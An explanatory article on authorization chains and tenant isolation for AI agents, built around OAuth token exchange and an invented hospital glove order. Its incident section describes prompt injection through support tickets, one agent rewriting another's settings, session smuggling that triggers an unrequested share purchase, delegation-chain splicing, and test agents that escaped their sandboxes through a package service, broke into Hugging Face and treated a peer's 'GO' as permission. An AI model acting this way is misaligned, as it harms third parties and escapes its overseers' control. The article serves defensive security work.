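# Authorization Chains and Trust-Domain Isolation for AI Agents Across Tenants and Organisations

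## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can search a catalogue, write to a database, send a message or place an order. To act on someone's behalf, it needs authority, meaning permissions that the services it calls will accept. Agents increasingly pass part of their work to other agents, and they have to pass on some of their authority with it. An authorization chain is the sequence of grants that links an action to the person or organisation that first authorised it, and each handover in the chain is a hop. A chain may start on an employee's laptop, run through a service that many customers share, and end at another company.

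*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers public code for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. A growing share of those tools carry out actions.

The example used throughout is invented. Dana, a buyer at a hospital, asks an agent on her laptop to order gloves. The laptop agent passes the job to a sourcing agent, which runs in the hospital's part of a shared procurement platform and deals with an ordering agent at a supplier. Dana, the hospital and the three agents are all principals, meaning people, organisations, agents or programs that can be given permissions. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in layers, with the human user at the top as the source of legitimate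 authority and the organisation that deploys the agent just below. That organisation can forbid what the user asks for, so Dana's order is legitimate only if the hospital lets her both buy gloves and use an agent to do it.

### Authentication, authorization and the access token

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization determines what that principal may do. Verifying that a request came from the sourcing agent does not establish whether the agent may spend €3,000 of the hospital's money this afternoon. For the same reason, Surapani and colleagues treat a language model's choice to call a tool as only a proposal, which another component must check against the permissions before the tool runs. An ordinary login also does not establish for whom an agent is acting. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term identity binding for the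 link between an agent and the principal it represents, and distinguishes it from delegation, which limits the authority the agent receives.

Programs usually get permission to act for a user online through OAuth 2.0, a standard that replaced the practice of giving the program the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that practice: the program had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, the user could not revoke one program's access without revoking every program's, and a break-in at any one program exposed everything the password protected.

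OAuth divides the work among four roles. The user (in the standard's own wording, the resource owner) can grant access. The client is the program that wants it. The authorization server checks the user's identity, obtains approval and issues access tokens. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and checks the token first. Hardt illustrates the sequence with a user who wants a printing service to print photographs from a photo-sharing site:

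1. The printing service asks for permission to fetch the photographs.
2. The user logs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and approves the request.
3. The printing service receives proof of the approval and trades it for an access token.
4. It presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photographs.

The printing service never sees the password. It holds a short digital credential with a limited lifetime and a limited scope, which is the set of actions, resources and conditions that a grant covers. In the glove order, Dana is the user and her laptop agent is the client. The hospital's login system is the authorization server, and the hospital's purchasing system is a resource server. A machine's role depends on the transaction. The sourcing agent acts as a server when the laptop agent calls it and as a client when it contacts the supplier,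 and this double role turns a single grant into a chain.

### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes two ways a user can lend authority to an agent. Under impersonation, the agent acts with the user's credentials, and a service that receives them cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the user gives the agent some of their rights, but the agent keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both.

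Impersonation and delegation produce different log entries. Suppose the laptop agent orders 200 boxes of gloves for Dana, but the hospital needed only 20. Under impersonation, the purchasing system records "Dana ordered 200 boxes of gloves", which names only Dana. Under delegation, it records "the laptop agent, acting for Dana, ordered 200 boxes of gloves", so an investigator has reason to ask whether the agent misread its instructions.

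Jones and colleagues note that an issuer can restrict impersonation by scope or time, or to a single use. In practice, though, an agent that acts under the user's identity often also has too much access. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents that people install on their own machines and run under their own accounts. Such an agent appears to be the user and can reach whatever the account can. The problem extends beyond personal machines. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it.

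When a chain includes several agents, a log entry needs more than two names. *SARC* (2026) proposes a framework for governing agents in which every log entry would list all the principals from the first one down, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out and the tool it used. The entry would also record the authority that all the parties in the chain had in common, and each rule the system checked, with its outcome. Most logs hold less detail than this, but without it an investigator who finds a wrong order at the supplier cannot tell which of three agents decided on it.

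### Trust domains and tenants

A token works only with systems that accept it. A trust domain is the set of systems that accept identities and tokens from the same issuing authority. The hospital's trust domain includes every system that relies on its login system. A tenant is one customer's separate share of a service that many customers use. The procurement platform has many tenants, including one that belongs to a rival hospital.

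Tenants and trust domains do not always match. If the platform issues tokens for all its customers, the agents of both hospitals share a trust domain but belong to different tenants. A valid signature then proves only that the platform issued the token, so the platform must also check which tenant the token belongs to. According to South, existing OAuth methods work well for an agent that uses several tools within one trust domain while its user is present. They may be inadequate when agents cross into other domains or keep working for hours after the user has left.

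### The confused deputy

Authority can end up serving the wrong party even when every grant is valid. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics there on how customers used the programming language. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer learned the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and supplied it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX.

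The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and its request to open a file didn't show which one applied. Hardy found problems with all the obvious repairs. A ban on file names in SYSX would block customers with a legitimate reason to write there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added one. The engineers built a command for switching explicitly between the two authorities, but some of their applications soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file grew until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no capability for the billing file could not point the compiler at it.

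Capabilities eliminate what security engineers call ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it can act on an object just by naming the object and the operation, because the system checks only which program made the request. Ordinary desktop computers rely on ambient authority, since a program runs with the permissions of the user who started it. An agent running under Dana's account can therefore open her mailbox as easily as the glove catalogue.

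*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the problem for agents as a condition. Let *R* be the set of all permitted pairs of a principal and a resource. An agent *a* that accesses a resource *t* for a user *u* is a confused deputy when

(*u*, *t*) ∉ *R* and (*a*, *t*) ∈ *R*,

that is, when the agent may use the resource and the user may not. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, the agent has it for administrative work, and the agent answers.

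### Why agents are more exposed than fixed programs

Tymshare's compiler was a fixed program. Only certain lines of its code opened files, and a patient engineer could have inspected them all. An agent's steps cannot be inspected in advance this way, because it chooses them as it goes, based on the text it receives. According to South, a button click or a completed form is a clear and auditable expression of what the user wants, whereas an agent may receive a long email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice command, and must work out for itself what the user has authorised. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "triage these tickets", an instruction that expresses a goal, from which the model infers a series of operations that nobody wrote down. An ordinary OAuth scope does little to define what the user has authorised. A scope such as "email.send" permits an agent to send email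 without specifying the recipient or the task.

Excess permission therefore matters more for an agent, which may use ambient authority that a fixed program would leave unused. A payroll program with needless access to the mail server won't use that access unless someone tampers with the program, because its code never calls for it. An agent may try one route after another towards a goal. NIST warns that agents may use unexpected tools or data along the way, or find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further access.

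The way language models handle text also makes the confused deputy problem worse. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no built-in division between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in material the model will read, as when a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Databases had a comparable flaw, which programmers fixed by making the database engine treat user input strictly as data. David C sees no such fix for language models and calls them an "inherently confusable deputy". He bases this on how the models work rather than on trials, and says only that complete prevention may never come.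 His advice, which holds even if he is too pessimistic, is to assume that whoever controls the text could use any tool the agent can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary, non-AI checks.

Injection also requires a broader reading of the formal condition. Dana may be entitled to everything the sourcing agent does for her, so comparing her permissions with the agent's reveals nothing wrong. But if a seller's catalogue page contains a hidden instruction to buy the most expensive gloves, the request really comes from the seller, who has no right to spend the hospital's money. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents, describes this as the old confused-deputy problem, now exploitable by anyone who can write what the agent reads.

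Such text can also come from other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission asking one that has it to act, and the second agent treating the request as a legitimate instruction. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt. If the supplier's ordering agent serves both hospitals, the rival's agent could ask it what Dana's hospital pays for gloves.

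The standard precaution is least privilege, which gives each principal only the permissions its task requires. For an agent, those permissions are hard to state in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST consultation paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. One approach is to leave the steps open and limit the results. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization envelope for a grant with explicit bounds on operations, objects, recipients, time and the number of further handovers. Dana can fix the product, the most her agent may spend and when it must stop, without knowing which catalogues it will search.

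### The glove order, hop by hop

Dana's chain has three hops, each with a narrower scope than the one before. This narrowing is called attenuation, and it is meant to prevent any receiver from getting more authority than the giver had.

| Hop | Giver and receiver | Scope | Time limit | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana to her laptop agent | Glove orders up to €5,000 | Until 17:00 | None; both are at the laptop |
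| 2 | Laptop agent to sourcing agent | One order of up to €3,000 | 30 minutes | Out of the terminal, into the hospital's tenant |
| 3 | Sourcing agent to the supplier's ordering agent | Fulfil one named order and read one delivery address | 10 minutes | Out of the tenant, into another organisation |

Attenuation applies to time as well as money. If the laptop agent makes its grant at 16:45, 30 minutes would run past Dana's 17:00 deadline, so the grant must be cut to 15 minutes. The kind of permission also changes at the third hop. The supplier's agent gets no right to spend money because it only needs to be told what to send and where. If Dana changes her mind at 14:20, she needs revocation, the withdrawal of a grant before it expires. By then, live grants may exist in three places.

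At the second hop, the chain leaves Dana's own laptop and enters the hospital's tenant on the platform. On the laptop, the agent runs alongside her files, saved passwords and open sessions, and anything it can reach there could leave with the request. On the platform, a rival hospital's agents use the same service, and only the separation between tenants stops them from reaching the hospital's prices and orders. The third hop crosses an organisational boundary to the supplier. The hospital's authorization server has no authority there unless the two organisations have agreed on it beforehand, and the supplier may recognise the procurement platform without knowing that Dana exists.

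## What has gone wrong when agents share or pass on access?

Access has already gone wrong at the kinds of crossing in Dana's chain: on a user's own device, inside an organisation's tenant, between tenants and between organisations. Some cases are thefts or faults in live services. In others, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, which shows that an attack can work but not how often it happens.

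The cases involve four kinds of failure. In the first, an agent keeps a long-lived credential that gives it far more access than its current task needs. In the second, the record of the original user is lost, so a service can't tell who is behind a request. In the third, an agent does something through another agent that its own permissions or tools would not allow. In the fourth, the software fails to separate agents, tenants or organisations that are supposed to be isolated from each other.

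| Case | Date | Kind | Main failure | Could an authorization chain have limited the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift tokens | August 2025 | Attack | Standing credentials too broad | Yes, with narrower and shorter grants |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | November 2025 | Demonstration | Lost record of the original user; authority gained through another agent | Yes, if the first grant covered only the task |
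| GitHub Copilot and Claude Code | September 2025 | Demonstration | Authority gained through another agent | No, because neither agent granted the other anything |
| Financial and research assistants | October 2025 | Demonstration | Authority gained through another agent | The share purchase, but not the data leak |
| Asana tool server | May to June 2025 | Software fault | Boundary did not hold | No, unless the faulty service checked it correctly |
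| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | Intrusion by another company's test agents | Boundary did not hold | Only where the agents relied on leaked credentials |

The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts, none of which tested a chain. It assumes a chain that narrows the scope at every hop, sets an expiry time and names each principal, and a final service that checks all of this before acting.

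### Standing credentials that were too broad

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Drift held OAuth access tokens for these connections, along with refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

In August 2025 an attacker stole these tokens. Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attacker used them from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker queried support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities, then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other cloud services.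 Google judged that collecting these credentials was the main purpose, so the stolen tokens could have led to break-ins at systems Drift had never connected to.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though fewer may have lost data. The attacker also went beyond Salesforce, using tokens from Drift's email connection on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

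Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform, which accepted valid tokens as its designers intended. The boundary between Salesloft and its customers' systems depended on Salesloft keeping those tokens secret. Nothing in Google's account suggests the attacker had to deceive the chat agent's language model. But an agent becomes more useful as it reaches more systems, and its operator then holds more tokens that could be stolen.

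Narrower grants would have limited what the thief could reach. The email theft is some direct evidence of this, because the attacker could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. A grant could be narrower still, covering one customer's record for the length of one conversation. A short lifetime helps only if it also applies to the refresh token, since a thief can use a working refresh token to keep obtaining new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use.

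### A lost record of the original user

The Drift tokens also made it harder to see who was acting. Larsen and colleagues advised companies to search their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the account Drift used. The attacker's queries and Drift's ordinary ones both appeared under that name, so Google published network addresses and software identifiers to help investigators tell them apart. The attacker had deleted some traces of the queries, but the logs survived. If each log entry had also named the person or task behind the query, the attacker's exports would have stood out because nobody at the company had requested them.

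In another case, a service recorded a user correctly, but someone else was giving the instructions. ServiceNow is a platform that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work, and Now Assist is its set of AI agents. In a demonstration that The Hacker News (2025) reported in November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created a low-privilege user who could write tickets but not read anyone else's. This user wrote a ticket containing an instruction for any agent that read it.

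An administrator then asked an agent to process the ticket. The agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but another agent on its team could read, create and update records. The summarising agent called on the record-keeping agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role and to email records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the ticket test.

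The instruction worked because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the user who starts the interaction. The ticket's author had no right to read the restricted record, but the administrator did. A chain that named the administrator and both agents would have been complete and valid, but it would have missed the ticket's author, whose instruction the agents were following. Checking the authority shared by all the parties in the chain would not have helped either, because both agents had the administrator's privileges.

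A chain could still have limited the harm if its first grant had been narrow. Suppose the administrator's request had given the summarising agent permission to read one ticket and nothing else. Attenuation would have applied the same limit to the record-keeping agent, however wide its usual powers, and neither agent could have opened the restricted ticket.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello does not call it a bug either, but he objects to the default settings, which put agents published to the same channel on one team where they can find one another, often without the administrator realising it. He recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools and keeping teams small, with a single task each. He also notes that the attack succeeds only when agents are allowed to use their tools without supervision. AppOmni sells a product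 that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its report describes a test and names no company that suffered an attack.

### Authority gained through another agent

Agents on the same machine can affect one another even when no feature connects them. Many programmers use several coding agents on the same project, for instance to have one review another's code. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the risk with GitHub Copilot and Claude Code in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, on the blog Embrace The Red.

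Rehberger had earlier shown that a prompt injection could make an agent loosen its own security settings. Willison (2025) notes that well-designed agents no longer allow this, but an agent that could not change its own settings could often still change another agent's settings files. In a later demonstration, planted text led Copilot to alter Claude Code's configuration. The next time the programmer used Claude Code, it loaded the changes and ran code chosen by the attacker. Claude Code could then alter Copilot's configuration in the same way.

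Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might improve its protections. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, independently found the same weakness and reported in March 2026 that it still worked even as agents' protections improved. Neither post describes an attack on a real victim.

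An authorization chain would not have helped much here, because Copilot neither requested nor received anything from Claude Code. Both ran under the programmer's account, which could write to both sets of files. A second agent on Dana's laptop could likewise alter the agent that orders gloves before the first hop, and every later grant would then look correct. Rehberger recommends keeping each agent's settings out of the other agents' reach and asking the user before an agent writes to such files.

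In the Copilot case, a compromised agent changed another agent's files. A malicious agent can also attack another agent just by exchanging messages with it. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described such an attack, which it called agent session smuggling. It tested the attack with Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different makers or organisations exchange tasks. Agents that use the protocol can retain earlier messages in a session, and a malicious agent can use that history to build trust over several exchanges.

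Unit 42 built a financial assistant that served the user and a malicious research assistant. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. In the first test, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, revealing the user's earlier conversation, its own instructions and a description of its tools. In the second test, the research assistant slipped in extra instructions before returning the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary.

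Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests. It found no flaw in the protocol and considered the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. Like AppOmni, it sells products that defend against the attacks it describes.

Attenuation limits only the authority passed down the chain. The research assistant had been asked only for news and had no permission to trade, but it obtained the trade by sending instructions back up the chain to the financial assistant, which did have permission. To prevent this, the financial assistant's own authority would have to be limited to what the request it was handling needed. If it had had read-only access while it fetched the news, the purchase would have failed. The leak is harder to stop this way, because the financial assistant needs the conversation to do its work and is allowed to send messages to the research assistant.

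Dana's order has the same weakness. The supplier's ordering agent is only allowed to fulfil one order, but it could ask the sourcing agent to add another or to reveal its spending limit. The sourcing agent's grant rules out a second order but does not stop the agent from disclosing its €3,000 limit, which would help the supplier set its price.

Signed credentials can prove which agent is at the other end of a session, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they cannot prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. It recommends requiring a person to approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the language model cannot influence.

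### A boundary that did not hold

Data can also cross between tenants without an attacker. On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a Model Context Protocol tool server to let customers' AI systems work with their Asana data. On 4 June, Asana found a bug in the server that could have exposed one customer's data to users at another, and took the server offline.

According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), the permissions of the person using the tool server limited the exposure to projects, tasks and similar items. Asana said that no hack had taken place, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data. On 16 June Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the tool server.

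Because AI systems were reading the data, copies could have ended up outside Asana. Asana asked customers to look through what they had retrieved and delete anything that belonged to someone else. Lee Neely, in the SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025), advised them to check AI-generated summaries and answers as well.

The published extracts do not explain what the faulty code did, so it is partly guesswork to say what a chain would have changed. Even if a chain names the right tenant, a tool server that skips the tenant check or gets it wrong can still answer a legitimate request with a rival hospital's glove prices. A second check in the database, independent of the tool server, would protect better against this kind of fault.

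In the most serious case, agents broke through a boundary themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had reduced the models' usual refusals for this purpose. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and most were not supposed to communicate with one another. But the agents could reach an internal service that had internet access so it could download and supply software packages.

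Agents used that service to get around both kinds of isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left notes in it for other agents to find, which turned it into a message board, and made it send internet requests on their behalf. The package service thus became a confused deputy, using its own internet access for agents that had none. This began in May, during training, and one team at OpenAI noticed some of it late that month. In early July, the people handling an outage of the service rebuilt it without knowing how important the message board was. The rebuild erased the board, but the agents had made a new one by 8 July.

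OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's report, which Willison quotes.

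The agents were looking for solutions to their test problems and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. Hugging Face had granted them no access. They found 14 working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the public internet and exploited unknown flaws in the company's software. OpenAI reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform.

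Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, likewise describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets, but it had not finished checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI (2026) reports that during the same incident the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two.

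No person directed the intrusion, and the agents gained nothing from it. Many already had the answer they needed but believed the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had left out safeguards that it applies to its public products, but the intrusion still damaged Hugging Face.

The agents also accepted permission from one another. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent noted in its reasoning that a step would do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

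A verifiable chain would have shown that the "GO" carried no authority, because the agent that posted it had no authority over Hugging Face's systems to pass on. But this check has to run in a component that the agents can't bypass, and these agents had found ways around the components meant to contain them. If the 14 exposed credentials had been short-lived and tied to a particular holder and task, they would probably have been useless to the agents. Those limits would not have fixed the software flaws that let the agents run code on Hugging Face's machines without anyone's permission.

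An authorization chain would also have done little to help trace the agents, because stolen credentials identify their owners, not the thief. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not which model the system used. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests four days later.

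## How is a chain of delegation recorded?

When the sourcing agent sends an order to the hospital's purchasing system, that system receives only the order and its token. It has had no contact with Dana or her laptop agent, so no one can trace the order back to Dana unless the token lists the earlier hops or someone records them elsewhere.

The published standard for such a list is OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), issued by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its examples involve ordinary online services, but the procedure works the same way for AI agents. The standard defines the list for JSON Web Tokens. A JSON Web Token is a set of named statements, called claims, which the issuer normally signs so that a recipient can detect later changes.

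### The exchange

In a token exchange, a program sends tokens to an authorization server and gets back a new one to use elsewhere. Jones and colleagues require every request to include a subject token, which identifies the principal on whose behalf the program is asking. The program may add an actor token, which identifies the principal that will act. It may also name the scope it wants and the service where it will use the new token.

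The program can get only impersonation unless it supplies an actor token, which allows the server to record a delegation. Jones and colleagues leave the decision whether to record one to each server's policy.

In a delegation, the `sub` claim identifies the subject, whose authority is being used, and the `act` claim identifies the actor currently using it. A subject token can also contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a principal allowed to become the actor.

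In the glove order, Dana logs in and approves the job, and the hospital's authorization server issues a token for her grant to the laptop agent:

```
{
  "iss": "hospital-login",
  "aud": "hospital-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "order-gloves-max-5000",
  "exp": "17:00",
  "may_act": { "sub": "laptop-agent" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `exp` is the expiry time and `aud` is the audience, meaning the intended recipient. Issuer and audience are the same because the laptop agent will only take this token back to the server to exchange it. Real tokens give times in seconds and usually have longer identifiers. The exchange then has three steps:

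1. At 14:00 the laptop agent sends this token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. It asks for a token addressed to the sourcing agent, for one order of up to €3,000.
2. The server validates both tokens and finds the laptop agent's name in the `may_act` claim.
3. The server issues a new token with Dana as the subject and the laptop agent as the actor.

Jones and colleagues require a server to validate both tokens, but they make `may_act` optional. They also let a server accept requests from programs it has not authenticated, but warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

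### Dana's chain, token by token

Suppose the hospital's tenant on the procurement platform accepts tokens from the hospital's authorization server. The laptop agent sends the sourcing agent the token it has just obtained:

```
{
  "iss": "hospital-login",
  "aud": "sourcing-agent",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "order-gloves-once-max-3000",
  "exp": "14:30",
  "act": { "sub": "laptop-agent" }
}
```

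To place the order in the purchasing system, the sourcing agent needs a token addressed to that system. It sends the authorization server the token above as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. The server makes the sourcing agent the current actor and moves the laptop agent down a level:

```
{
  "iss": "hospital-login",
  "aud": "purchasing-system",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "order-gloves-once-max-3000",
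  "exp": "14:30",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sourcing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "laptop-agent" }
  }
}
```

The purchasing system may in turn have to reserve the money in the hospital's budget system. A third exchange adds a third level, shown here without the other claims:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-system",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sourcing-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "laptop-agent" }
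    }
  }
}
```

The outermost name is always the current actor and the innermost is the first, so an investigator reads the path from the inside out. The subject is still Dana. The supplier's ordering agent does not appear because that hop involves another organisation's authorization server.

### What the nested names leave out

Jones and colleagues say that a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. They call the earlier actors in this list "informational only". Suppose the hospital learns that one version of the laptop agent misreads quantities. A purchasing system that follows the standard cannot refuse an order on the grounds that the faulty agent appears further down the list. The authorization server would have to refuse the token exchange earlier.

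The list also omits the limits set at each hop. An `act` claim only identifies an actor, so it can't hold that actor's scope or expiry time. The purchasing system can read the €3,000 limit but not Dana's original €5,000. If the server had raised the limit to €8,000 by mistake, the token would look just as valid.

Expiry times have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that does not closely tie the new token to the old one. In their delegation example, the new token expires 59 minutes later than the subject token used to obtain it. The hospital's server therefore has to enforce Dana's 17:00 deadline itself.

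The list also contains no evidence from the agents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the authorization server builds the list alone and the agent passing on its authority signs nothing. If the laptop agent's maker denied that the agent had handed over the job, the hospital could produce only its own server's records.

### How an agent could falsify the chain

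An agent cannot delete a name from a signed token without invalidating the signature. To falsify the record, it has to get the authorization server to sign a false list or keep a hop off the list.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, describes how an attacker can get a false delegation chain signed. Suppose the hospital's finance director has a payments agent that works only for her. An attacker takes over the sourcing agent, which holds a token for Dana's order, and finds the payments agent's credential in a shared log. The sourcing agent sends Dana's token as the subject token and the stolen credential as the actor token. Both are genuine, so a server that only checks each one separately will issue a signed token with the payments agent as the current actor and the laptop agent below it. This token falsely shows Dana's job passing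 directly from the laptop agent to the payments agent, and it omits the sourcing agent.

The sourcing agent could already use Dana's authority, so the false link gives it less than it might seem. But the logs would now attribute its actions to the payments agent, and the purchasing system might let it do anything reserved for that agent. The rule about earlier actors doesn't prevent this, because the payments agent appears as the current actor. The write-up also describes the attack on a multi-tenant platform, where one customer's agent could appear as the actor in another customer's chain and read that customer's data.

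Chiradeep (2026) bases the argument on the text of the standard, analysed with the help of two AI models, and reports no test on a live server. Chiradeep defended the argument on the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth working group. Jean-François Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, replied that each authorization server must decide whether an agent may pass authority on, and doubted that one rule could fit every case. He also objected to the main real-world precedent, a flaw in Microsoft's login service, which he traced to unsigned tokens and a missing tenant check. Chiradeep conceded that the flaw's connection to the argument was weaker than first claimed.

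The standard allows a server to refuse such a request, so the danger depends on how many servers fail to check. Chiradeep believes that no mainstream authorization server validates the integrity of delegation chains, but offers no survey as evidence.

One possible check compares the audience of the subject token with the name in the actor token. Dana's token is addressed to the sourcing agent, so the payments agent's credential would not match and the server would refuse the request. Chiradeep notes some limits to this check. The sourcing agent could get around it by first asking for a token addressed to the payments agent, which a server with lax checks might issue. Some tokens have several audiences or none. An agent under heavy load may also run as dozens of copies with different names, which the server would have to recognise as the same agent.

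A `may_act` claim would help by listing the agents that Dana or the hospital has approved. But Ayesha Dissanayaka, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that an agent often discovers which other agents it needs only while doing the work. Nobody could write a complete list in advance, and such a list could make the token very large. Chiradeep would check both that the token was meant for this actor and that the actor had permission to act for the user.

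Leaving a hop out of the chain can be easier than inventing one. An agent can request an exchange without an actor token, and if the server permits impersonation, the new token will not name the agent as the actor. The sourcing agent can also lend its own token to another agent. Liu and colleagues recommend tying each token to a cryptographic key that only its rightful holder has, so that a borrowed token fails. Even then, the sourcing agent could take instructions from another agent and send the requests itself. A record of token exchanges cannot show that hop, because nobody asked for a token. Whoever wrote the malicious ServiceNow ticket was missing from the chain for the same reason.

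### Proposals for a fuller record

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, published by South and several colleagues in January 2025, proposes adding three agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets the agent's limits. A service would have to trust whoever vouched for the user and the agent.

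That design comes from a research paper. Most of the later proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them. An individual draft is not a standard, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Its authors may change or abandon it.

Liu and colleagues propose a claim called `delegation_chain`, which would sit beside `act` and contain a record of each hop, newest first. In simplified form, the laptop agent's grant to the sourcing agent would look like this:

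```
{
  "delegator_id": "laptop-agent",
  "delegatee_id": "sourcing-agent",
  "delegation_timestamp": "14:00",
  "scope": "order-gloves-once-max-3000",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}
```

The authorization server must sign every record (`as_signature`). Liu and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that the delegating agent sign it too. In their version of the exchange, the delegating agent makes the request, so the laptop agent would request the sourcing agent's token and could sign the record at the same time. The server could also pause and request Dana's approval for the hop, for instance if the sourcing agent is new to her or the job involves money.

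When the agent also signs the record, a verifier can check it against the agent's public key instead of relying on the server alone. The signature also makes splicing riskier for a dishonest agent. The sourcing agent could still try to pass Dana's authority to the payments agent, but it would have to sign that hop, which would leave evidence against it.

A dishonest server would be harder to catch because each signature covers the names, time and limits of one hop but doesn't tie the record to the one before it. Suppose the sourcing agent once passed a job to the payments agent on the finance director's behalf and signed the record. A compromised server could attach that record to the laptop agent's record from Dana's order. Both signatures would be genuine, and the names would form a continuous chain. Liu and colleagues argue that two signatures stop a compromised server from forging delegations,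 which is true of a single record but not of the whole chain. A reference to the user's original consent in each record would expose the mismatch, but not every deployment has to include one.

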